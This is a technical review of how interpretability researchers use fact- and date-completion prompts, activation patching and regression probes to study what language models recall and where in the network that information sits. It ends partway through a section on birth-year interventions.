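# Date and fact completion prompts as tests of what language models know and where they hold it

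## What a knowledge-completion prompt is and why dates suit it

A knowledge-completion prompt is an unfinished sentence or short question whose correct next words depend on a property of something named or described in it. For example, "The American Civil War ended in the year" has one correct continuation, 1865. A language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, can often supply that year. Because the year is not in the prompt, the model must have acquired it in training, and it must become available somewhere between the model's first and last layers. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside trained models, use such prompts to score a model's answers and examine the computation that produces them.

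*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents each fact as a tuple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation, and an object, which is the answer. For example, the subject might be the American Civil War, the relation "year of ending" and the object 1865. The prompt expresses the subject and relation in ordinary words and stops just before the answer. The paper uses the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". This scheme lets a researcher change the subject or the relation while keeping the other fixed. Replacing the American Civil War with the Crimean War changes the answer to 1856, while replacing "ended" with "began" in the Civil War prompt changes it to 1861.

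A prompt whose answer has to come from training is a recall prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses a similar-looking kind, the year-span prompt, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The prompt doesn't refer to a particular war, so there is no fact to recall. The text itself limits the answer, since only endings from 33 upwards are acceptable.

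A recall prompt tests stored knowledge of a named object, while a year-span prompt tests whether a model can use a number in the text, together with general expectations such as how long wars tend to last. A model that had memorised a list of wars and dates, but had not learned that 1865 comes after 1856, would do well on recall prompts and badly on year-span prompts. The opposite would be true of a model that could order numbers but had learned no history. Findings about one design therefore do not carry over to the other without a separate experiment.

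### One prompt inside a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes, drawn from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 that much of this work uses). The model turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two outputs to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ* is

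$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* comes from the attention heads and *m* from the MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Only attention moves information between positions, and it only looks backwards.

Because of that last restriction, the model has no access to "Civil War" when it processes "American". It can first read the whole name at "War", the last subject token, so that is the earliest position where it could assemble knowledge of this particular war. But the vector at "War" cannot depend on the relation, because "ended in the year" comes later; the vector is the same whether the sentence continues with "ended" or "began". The model therefore has to combine subject and relation at a later position, at the latest the final one, where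 it makes its prediction. There it multiplies the last residual-stream vector by a matrix (the unembedding) to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers have three basic tools for looking at the steps in between. The first is a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict a property, such as the year a war ended, from the activations at some layer and position. A good probe shows that the activations correlate with the property. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this gives no evidence that the model uses that information for its prediction.

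The logit lens needs no fitting. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector came from the last layer, and lists the tokens that score highest. Hanna and colleagues also apply it to the output of a single attention head to see what that head adds.

Activation patching is the only one of the three methods that changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt, replaces one activation with the saved value, and measures how much the answer changes.

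### What dates make easier

"The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris", "France" or "the". Far fewer plausible continuations follow "ended in the year", and normally only one year counts as correct.

Years also have an order, so the size of an error can be measured. A model that dates the end of the American Civil War to 1864 is off by one year, while one that answers 1648 is off by 217, and the two have presumably gone wrong in different ways. No agreed scale of this kind exists for wrong capitals or wrong employers. The order also helps researchers study a model's internals, because a probe can fit a number instead of choosing between unrelated labels, and an intervention can push an answer earlier or later. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that patching activations along single directions, chosen to predict quantities such as birth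 years, changed the quantities the models gave accordingly.

### What dates make harder

The first problem is that GPT-2's tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens. Hanna and colleagues explain that multiples of 100 and twentieth-century years therefore tend to be one token, while rarer years are two. Because "1700" is always a single token in ordinary text, the model has no basis for predicting "00" after "17", even where 1700 would be a sensible answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore removed all single-token years from their prompts.

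Later tokenizers mostly split numbers by a fixed rule. Those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024). *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes the same rule for Llama 3. More recent models differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the newest open-weight GPT models also use groups of up to three digits, while Qwen gives each digit its own token. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) reports two-digit pieces for OLMo, single digits for Gemma, and single digits after an extra leading token for Phi. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports the same extra token, a space, for Mistral.

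Applied to 1865, the rules give this:

| Model family | Pieces of 1865 | What the first piece settles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18, 65 (or 1865 whole, if frequent enough) | the century, or the year |
| OLMo | 18, 65 | the century |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 186, 5 | the decade |
| Qwen, Gemma | 1, 8, 6, 5 | the millennium |
| Phi, Mistral | a space, then 1, 8, 6, 5 | nothing |

So if the researcher scores only the next token, the same prompt is a different test for different models. Scoring this way is common practice. Geva and colleagues, for example, count "Wash" as the answer when the full answer is "Washington". Under that rule, Llama 3 would get credit for "186" whether it was going to produce 1865 or 1861, and Qwen would get credit for "1", which is right for every year from 1000 to 1999.

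Supplying the century in the prompt ("ended in the year 18") fixes this for a tokenizer that splits years in half. It worsens the problem for a tokenizer that groups digits in threes, because the model's training data would not have contained years tokenized as "18" followed by "65".

It is less clear whether the splitting makes the model worse at handling dates. Bhatia and colleagues tested date comparison, date arithmetic and questions about a passage, but not recall. They report that heavier splitting is associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. But Qwen2.5 7B, whose tokenizer separates every digit, averaged 57.1% over the three tasks, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer splits dates less. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

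A second difficulty is that different kinds of dates are correlated. Someone who died in 1850 was almost certainly born after 1740, so a probe that predicts birth years well may be relying on information about the death year or the general period. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* reports that its patching experiments had large side effects on properties other than the intended one, and takes this as a sign that some directions encode generic number ranges. In the largest model it examined, the intended effect stood out more clearly from the side effects, so property-specific directions may exist as well.

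A model can also complete a prompt correctly by guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) describes "prompt bias" for places. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together, whoever Adam Doe is. There is no obvious reason why the same effect would not occur with years. For example, a model that completed every sentence about the end of a war with "1945" would be right about the Second World War even if it had not recalled when that war ended.

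### A worked example with invented numbers

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the item under test. One such pair is "The American Civil War ended in the year 18", which should end in 65, and "The Crimean War ended in the year 18", which should end in 56. This example assumes that the tokenizer makes "65" and "56" one token each after "18", and that it splits "Crimean" into two tokens so that both names fill three positions. Both assumptions need checking for a real model. Hanna and colleagues used only centuries from the 1100s to the 1700s, so their prompts don't help check 1856 or 1865.

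The experiment has three runs, following the standard recipe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). The clean run uses the American Civil War prompt, and the corrupted run uses the Crimean War prompt. The patched run also uses the Crimean War prompt, but replaces the residual stream at "War" in one middle layer with its value from the clean run. All the probabilities here are invented.

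| Run | Probability of "65" | Probability of "56" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (American Civil War) | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Corrupted (Crimean War) | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |
| Patched (Crimean War, one activation replaced) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The logit difference is the logit of "65" minus the logit of "56". Because softmax divides both by the same total, it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities: ln(0.60/0.03) is 3.00. The patch raised it by 2.77. Zhang and Nanda divide this change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration:

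$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.69 + 2.08}{3.00 + 2.08} \approx 0.55$$

One vector has moved the answer a little over half of the way from the Crimean War to the American Civil War.

A rise in the probability of "65" from 0.05 to 0.30 is harder to interpret than a change in the logit difference between the two endings. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels anything that favours both endings equally, such as a component that promotes two-digit numbers in general.

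The logit difference has its own weakness, which they also describe. Suppose, using the invented numbers, that a patch only broke the computation and left both endings at a probability of 0.01. The logit difference would be zero and the normalised score would be 2.08/5.08, or 0.41, even though no information about the American Civil War had arrived. Checking the two probabilities separately would reveal the problem. In the table, the probability of "65" did go up.

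The choice of pair also limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts ask about a war, use the word "ended" and have an answer in the 1800s, so a component that deals only with those shared features will show no effect, even if the model needs it to answer. To find the part of the model that handles the relation, the researcher would change "ended" to "began" and keep the same war.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the answer. If two attention heads can each supply the year alone, corrupting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who patched only from corrupted to clean would miss both.

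### Controls

Matched token lengths are the first requirement, because patching copies a vector from one position to the same position in another prompt. If the names differ in length, the words after them no longer align, and "year" lines up with "the". Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal token counts. They compared swapping the subject, as in a minimal pair, with Meng and colleagues' method of adding random noise to the subject's vectors. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the peak effect of patching MLPs was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping wherever a suitable name exists, arguing that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occurred in training.

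Paraphrasing a query guards against answers that depend on one wording. Saynova and colleagues count a prediction as confident only if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the query. A model that always answers 1945 would still pass this test, but changing the subject to another real or invented one would reveal the problem. Saynova and colleagues used made-up names to collect confident answers that must rest on surface cues, because a model cannot have memorised anything about those names.

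As a control for a probe, the researcher shuffles the labels, randomly reassigning the years among the wars, and fits the probe again. If it does about as well as before, its success came from its own capacity to fit the data and is little evidence about the activations.

Finally, many studies keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly, because there is no recall to trace when it fails. Geva and colleagues did this and were left with 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL. Saynova and colleagues judged that the model likely relied on heuristics for 510 of these, such as guessing a nationality from the sound of a name, and that it was unlikely to have memorised the answers to 365, because their subjects were too obscure. The second figure is an estimate, since it uses Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurred in training. Even so, a correct answer is weak evidence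 of recall, and mixing recall with guesses and heuristics affects the results. Saynova and colleagues' patching and information-flow experiments linked exact recall to MLPs in the middle layers, and guesses and heuristics to late MLPs at the final position.

The filter also biases the sample towards famous subjects, because models answer questions about them correctly more often. With dates, it removes every near miss, even though one reason for using dates was that they show how far off a wrong answer is.

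## What the answers alone show

The simplest way to use a completion prompt is to score the answer and ignore how the model produced it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a standard test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took facts from existing databases and wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for birthplaces. To test a fact, they filled in the subject and left the answer blank. Their best model was BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, so the blank could be anywhere in the sentence, whereas with a GPT model it has to be at the end.

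Each model ranked the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models shared. It scored 1 for a fact if the right token came first and 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues averaged these scores within each relation and then across relations. They used only facts with single-token answers, which avoided split answers but left out many facts.

On the largest set, 34,039 facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, BERT-large scored 32.3%. That is only 10.3 points more than the 22.0% it would have scored by always giving the most frequent answer for each relation. The clearest evidence of recall came from two relations in which every subject has its own answer, such as capitals. BERT-large scored 74.5% on these, while always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 1.8%.

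LAMA also included the birth dates of 1,825 people. BERT-large got 1.4% of them right, slightly below the 1.9% scored by always giving the most frequent answer. Because the scoring gave no credit for near misses, the result doesn't show whether BERT was typically wrong by a year or by a century.

Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates worked better for some relations, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. This holds only if every correct answer reflects knowledge, and they warned that BERT-large might have learned which words tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts.

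### Guessing from names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that BERT often bases its answers on how a name looks. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, also a French actor.

To measure the effect, they removed questions in which a name hints at the answer. One filter deleted facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". It removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter prompted BERT for the language, city or country where each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the fact if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions. BERT-base, the smaller version, scored 29.2% on the full set, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both.

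The remaining questions do not seem to have been much harder in general. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced the name, so that the model could not see the spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The nine points that BERT-base lost were not all guesses, though, and are better read as the part of its score that is in doubt. BERT may have known Jean Marais's native language, for example, but the filter would delete the question anyway, because a correct answer to it can't distinguish knowledge from a guess.

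Poerner and colleagues didn't apply the name filter to birth dates. First names go in and out of fashion, so a name could suggest a decade just as it suggests a language.

### Dependence on wording

A low score can also result from a badly worded prompt. LAMA's template for occupations was "[S] is a ___ by profession", and *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) suggests that a model may do better with "Obama worked as a". *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) collected alternative prompts automatically by mining text and paraphrasing existing prompts. Combining the answers from several prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata facts from 31.1% with the hand-written templates to 39.6%. Some of this gain may not reflect knowledge, because a search for high-scoring prompts will also favour wordings that happen to push a model towards the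 most common answer.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when the wording changes. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Consistency was "generally low" for BERT and lower still for two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, though both beat BERT on other tasks. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel covered only relations with one correct answer, and that the models could choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation. A short list makes accidental agreement more likely, so the models were probably less consistent in free completion.

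These scores are out of date, because BERT and its relatives are tiny by present standards, but larger models still depend on wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on a set of school science questions fell by 12 to 13% in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The largest effect in recent work comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which tested 31 open models. Its prompts begin with a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model can answer from memory (Warsaw) or copy from the prompt (London). The researchers asked in five ways: as a question, as the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", as "Poland's capital is", and with "I learned that" or "Of course" before the first unfinished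 sentence. They ran 2,000 prompts of each kind on each model.

Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases with the question, 71% with the bare sentence and 95% with "Of course". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points, but its results section gives 95. Phrasing changed the results for GPT-2 models by only 7 to 16 points. In the Pythia family, the effect grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, so larger models are not necessarily more stable.

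Without the false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got capitals right at least 85% of the time, so ignorance does not explain the 0%. It does explain why small models failed when asked who wrote a book. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author even when nothing in the prompt misled them. Fouilhé and colleagues add that every model still preferred the true answer to a random wrong one at least half of the time, but guessing between two options would also be right half of the time.

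The surrounding text also affects the answers. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers copied from the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in the post-trained Qwen3-4B. Changing the statement to "is not London" had little effect on how often the smallest Pythia model favoured the city named in the prompt, but lowered that share by 42 percentage points in the largest.

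The 95 points don't measure the effect of wording on ordinary recall, because all these prompts contained a false answer that the model could copy. The researchers tested the five wordings only on capitals, and none of the study's six relations was a date. They also used plain text without the chat format that post-trained models are trained to use, and limited answers to ten tokens, which leaves a reasoning model no room to reason.

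*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) tests a milder change that involves no false statement. A direct question asks for the capital of Germany. In the indirect version, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for its political capital, and the model must say which city Alex goes to. The study covered 1,742 facts, nine relations, five languages and nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The main comparison used invented names that did not occur in the large text collections the researchers searched.

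Accuracy was generally lower with the indirect version, but the size of the drop varied widely. Accuracy fell most on questions about capitals, native languages and headquarters. It hardly fell on questions about continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from, and it rose on questions about manufacturers in English and Chinese. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but this pattern was weaker in Qwen. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones in the English prompts usually changed accuracy by about a point or less.

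In the indirect version, the model has to work out which country the story is about before it can recall the fact. A wrong answer could come from either step, so the drop does not show that the fact became harder to retrieve.

### Dates

Tests of historical dates often combine recall with reasoning. *HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025) built a database of more than 10 million dated events from Wikipedia in ten languages and tested five models, of which GPT-4o did best. It has separate tasks for dating events, ordering them and calculating durations, among others, but a model that orders two events wrongly may have recalled the wrong years or failed to compare the right ones.

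In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) checked that GPT-4.1 could date events before asking it to order them. They asked it for the year of each event in a set of twentieth-century events from Wikipedia and kept only those for which it gave the exact year. From these they took 100 events, one for each year of the century. They then gave the model shuffled lists of events, 20 of each length, and asked it to put each list in chronological order.

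| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 6% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 17% |

Kendall's τ compares two orderings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed, so the share of wrong pairs in the last column is (1 − τ)/2.

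The error rate per pair, shown in the last column, was about the same for lists of 5, 10 and 20 events, even though the share of perfect lists fell fast, as Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman stress. A list of five events contains ten pairs, and the model got an average of 0.6 of them wrong, which was enough to make more than half of the lists imperfect. The perfect result for two events is weak evidence that short lists are easier, because a model that got 6% of pairs wrong would get 20 out of 20 right nearly three times in ten. The ordering itself clearly gets worse only beyond 20 events.

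The model made mistakes about events whose years it had just given correctly, so a model that can give a year on request may not be able to use it in another task. GPT-5 ordered lists of every length perfectly at medium or high reasoning effort, but not at low effort. Presumably the extra reasoning lets it write down the years and then sort them, although the result does not prove this. The check used only one question per event, and a model that passes with one wording might fail with another.

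The way a prompt writes a date can matter as much as the way it asks the question. Bhatia and colleagues wrote the same dates in several formats. GPT-4o-mini was right 71.2% of the time when the day, month and year had slashes between them, and 61.2% when the same digits ran together. To relate such differences to tokenization, they defined a fragmentation ratio, which is near 0 when the tokens match the day, month and year and rises as a tokenizer splits them up:

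$$F = 0.10 \cdot s + 0.10 \cdot d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

Here *s* is 1 if the tokenizer splits a day, month or year, and *d* is 1 if it loses the separators. *N* − *N*<sub>b</sub> is how many more tokens there are than in a clean split, and θ measures how much the tokens differ from those of the clean split.

Across six models and four periods, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy was −0.61, so accuracy tended to be lower on more fragmented dates. Across six models and six formats, it was −0.42. Neither figure isolates the tokenizer's effect. Dates from 2010 to 2025, on which the models did best, are less fragmented under most tokenizers, but they probably also occur more often in recent training data. The paper is also inconsistent about formats, first describing dates with separators as more fragmented and later as less fragmented. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge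 that they have not rigorously evaluated the ratio, and none of their tasks tested recall.

### Wrong answers that hide knowledge

The LAMA results suggested that a model can know something about a fact even when its first answer is wrong. BERT's first choice was right for about a third of the Wikidata facts, but the right answer was among its top ten choices about 60% of the time. Some of that difference comes from knowing only what kind of word belongs in the blank, because a list of ten European cities will often include the right one.

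Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, summarises the result of Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-out* (2025) as showing that a model can hold more factual knowledge internally than it expresses in the text it generates. Supporting such a claim requires comparing the model's answers with a second measurement, taken from its activations. It is difficult to show that the measurement method did not itself supply the knowledge missing from the answers.

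Cárdenas Piepereit studied a related failure, in which a model can't name an ordinary object from a description that omits the name. The study tested three small models on 200 objects. Qwen2-0.5B named 30, SmolLM2-1.7B named 148 and Phi-3-mini named 138. In another 65, 33 and 39 cases, respectively, the model failed to produce the name but still matched it to the right description among four. In these cases, the completion score alone would suggest that the model didn't know the name, even though it passed the matching test.

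One measure compared the model's activation after the description with its activation after the name. It ranked the true name among eleven candidates, the other ten being names of objects about as familiar to the model. The score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and random ranking would average 0.27. At the best layer the three models scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91, so the activation after a description carried information about the name.

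Another measure was activation patching. Copying the activations of the whole description into a prompt with an empty description made the name far more probable, but that is almost the same as pasting in the description. Copying only the activation at the final position, halfway through the model's layers, had very little effect, making the name at most about 1.2 times as probable as the same patch from an unrelated description did. A third method, which inserts the activation into a separate prompt and reads what the model predicts next, stayed close to chance.

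Cárdenas Piepereit then compared objects that a model had failed to name with similar objects it had named, using 15, 30 and 34 pairs in the three models. The similarity scores did not differ significantly, but with so few pairs this is weak evidence that there was no difference. Patching had a smaller effect for the unnamed objects in all three models, and Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the information about the name was "reduced but not absent".

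A further test measured whether a description and its paraphrase produce activations that are as similar when the model fails to name the thing described as when it succeeds. In Phi-3-mini, any loss of similarity was within the margin set in advance. SmolLM2 showed a loss, but further checks did not confirm it. Qwen2 had too few pairs to tell.

The study's one human author set the question and made the methodological decisions, while AI agents wrote the test items, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The study also covers only three small models and the names of household objects, so it is at most suggestive about dates. A model could fail to give 1865 while its activations carry some information about the year, but these results are not enough to infer that.

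### What a correct completion supports

Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as being able to predict the hidden answer in sentences that express it. This leaves open how many of those sentences the model has to get right. If one is enough, a model gets credit for a fact it can produce only after "Of course". If it has to succeed with every wording, hardly any model would count as knowing anything. Any threshold in between, such as the five agreeing rewordings that Saynova and colleagues required, is the researcher's choice, and a claim that a model "knows" a date means little without that threshold.

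A correct answer is also weaker evidence of recall if it was easy to guess. In LAMA, always giving the most frequent answer was correct for 22.0% of the Wikidata facts but only 1.9% of the birth dates. A correct birth year is therefore better evidence of recall than a correct native language, unless the name or the rest of the prompt narrows the period.

If a model gives the right year across several wordings and enough different wars, a researcher can reasonably conclude that it learned from its training when those wars ended. A wrong answer to one prompt does not support the conclusion that the model hasn't learned the date, since the wording may be at fault or the correct year may have ranked second. A correct answer does not show how the model produced it. One model might complete "The American Civil War ended in the year" with "1865" from an association with the war's full name, and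 another from a looser association between "Civil War" and the 1860s.

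## Decoding dates from activations and testing whether the model uses them

When a model completes "The American Civil War ended in the year" with 1865, its activations must have carried enough information to favour that year over 1864. Researchers look for this information with probes and interventions. The two methods can give different results because activations also carry information that doesn't affect the answer.

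### How a regression probe works

A regression probe is a linear probe that predicts a number. To build one for years of death, a researcher runs a long list of people's names through the model and saves one layer's residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, this vector has 4,096 entries. The researcher stacks the vectors for *n* people into a table *A* with *n* rows and 4,096 columns, and puts their years of death in a list *y*.

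The probe is a list of weights *w*, one for each entry. To predict when someone died, the researcher multiplies each entry of that person's vector by its weight and adds up the results. (Subtracting the averages from *A* and *y* beforehand removes the need for a constant.) Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights:

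$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Aw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

Here ‖*y* − *Aw*‖² is the total squared error, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *I* is the identity matrix. If λ is 0, ridge regression is the same as ordinary least squares.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of its sample, so the researcher should test it on names left out of the fitting. The usual score is

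$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where ŷ is the predicted year and ȳ the average year. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and moving an activation along it makes the probe's predicted year later. Many of the interventions below push activations along such directions. Researchers have fitted probes to predict historical dates and also when a model learned a fact.

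### Decoding dates from names and titles

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes to three sets of dated items. They used cross-validation to choose the λ that gave the best predictions of each training item from the others. The table gives R² on items left out of the fitting, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Items and date | Number | Period | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
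|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| New York Times headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It would have done better than the linear probe if the date were present only in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Instead, it did about as well in the 70B model and worse on all three sets in the 7B model.

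Songs by one band tend to come from the same years, so a probe could predict release dates well by learning which band made a song. To prevent this, Gurnee and Tegmark never put works by the same creator in both the training and the test set.

They also varied the text before the name. Adding a question about the fact, such as "What was the release date of" before a title, made little or no difference to the probe's scores. This fits their suggestion that the model has reason to assemble what it knows about a name as it reads it, because any question could follow. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

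A probe can reach an R² of 0.835 for historical figures without dating their deaths precisely. The deaths span almost three thousand years, so a probe can score very well by putting people in the right century. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that predicting the average year of death for each person's true century would score 1.00 after rounding. Barenholtz's refitted probe for Llama-2-7B scored 0.78, but half of its predictions were off by more than 95 years, and within a century the correlation between predicted and true years was only 0.12. Such a probe can't distinguish 1865 from 1856. The release dates are a harder test of precision because they span only seventy years. If the works were spread evenly over that period, an R² of 0.885 would correspond to a typical error of about seven years.

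Barenholtz also tested how much of this result static word vectors could reproduce without a language model. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a person's name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors that each represent one person's whole Wikipedia article reached 0.80, and Llama-2-7B reached 0.82 on the same people, a difference within the margin of error. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a possible reason. How often two words for times occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times are, and the paper shows mathematically that this is enough to arrange dates in order along a curve in word vectors. It also finds similar curves in language models.

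The comparison favors the Wikipedia vectors because each already identifies a specific person, whereas Llama has to infer who is meant from the name, and because the dates also come from Wikipedia. Even so, Barenholtz is right that a high R² does not show that a model has anything like a timeline. Imprecision is the more serious problem for recall, because word associations can place someone in the Victorian period but a recall prompt requires the year.

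### Leaving out a whole century

Suppose a model had a separate feature for each century, but its activations didn't encode the order of the centuries. A probe could still predict years well, because fitting it would assign the right number to each feature. The order would then come from the researcher's labels, not the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by fitting the probe without anyone from one century and then using it to predict when those people died. If the century had its own unrelated feature, the probe could not have learned what that feature meant. They scored each prediction by proximity error, the share of people whose predicted years are closer to the person's true death year than the person's own prediction. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. In Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.115 with the century included in the fitting and 0.119 without it. In the 7B model,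 it rose from 0.129 to 0.133.

This makes it very unlikely that the model has a separate, unrelated feature for each century. The model could still have overlapping features for periods that cross century boundaries, such as the Renaissance or the Victorian age, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that such features could pass the test. Most of the centuries left out of training also fall between centuries the probe was trained on, so the probe only has to interpolate.

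Barenholtz made the test harder by dividing the figures into five large blocks by year of death and leaving out one block at a time. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell to 0.19. The median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814, but only 97 to 133 years for the three blocks in between, not much worse than the 95 years without any block left out. The probe could estimate dates that fell between those it was trained on, but did poorly on dates outside that range. Static word vectors showed the same pattern with larger errors, so success on the middle blocks is weak evidence that the model has organised dates into a timeline of its own.

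### Time neurons

None of these results shows that the model uses the date. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. A neuron's input weights determine what activates it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. The activity of some of the neurons they found followed dates quite closely, although the model had been trained only to predict the next token.

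One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They fixed the neuron at the same value for every token and repeated this with a range of values. Changing this one value could change the predicted decade for all three works they report (a song, a film and a book).

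This test used only three examples, and because it changed the neuron at every token, it does not show where in the prompt the neuron matters. The researchers also set neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where zeroing each neuron worsened prediction most. For neuron 3610, only two of the ten involved the digits of a year, as in "1958–19", and most of the others involved the titles of songs and albums. For another time neuron, in layer 18, none of the ten involved a year. These neurons evidently do more than help the model state dates, although information about when a song came out may also help it predict the title.

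### Pushing a birth year along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested interventions much more widely. They also changed the probe's target from the true birth year to the year the model gave when asked. If the model wrongly dates someone's birth to 1910, that year is the right target for a study of how it produces its answer.

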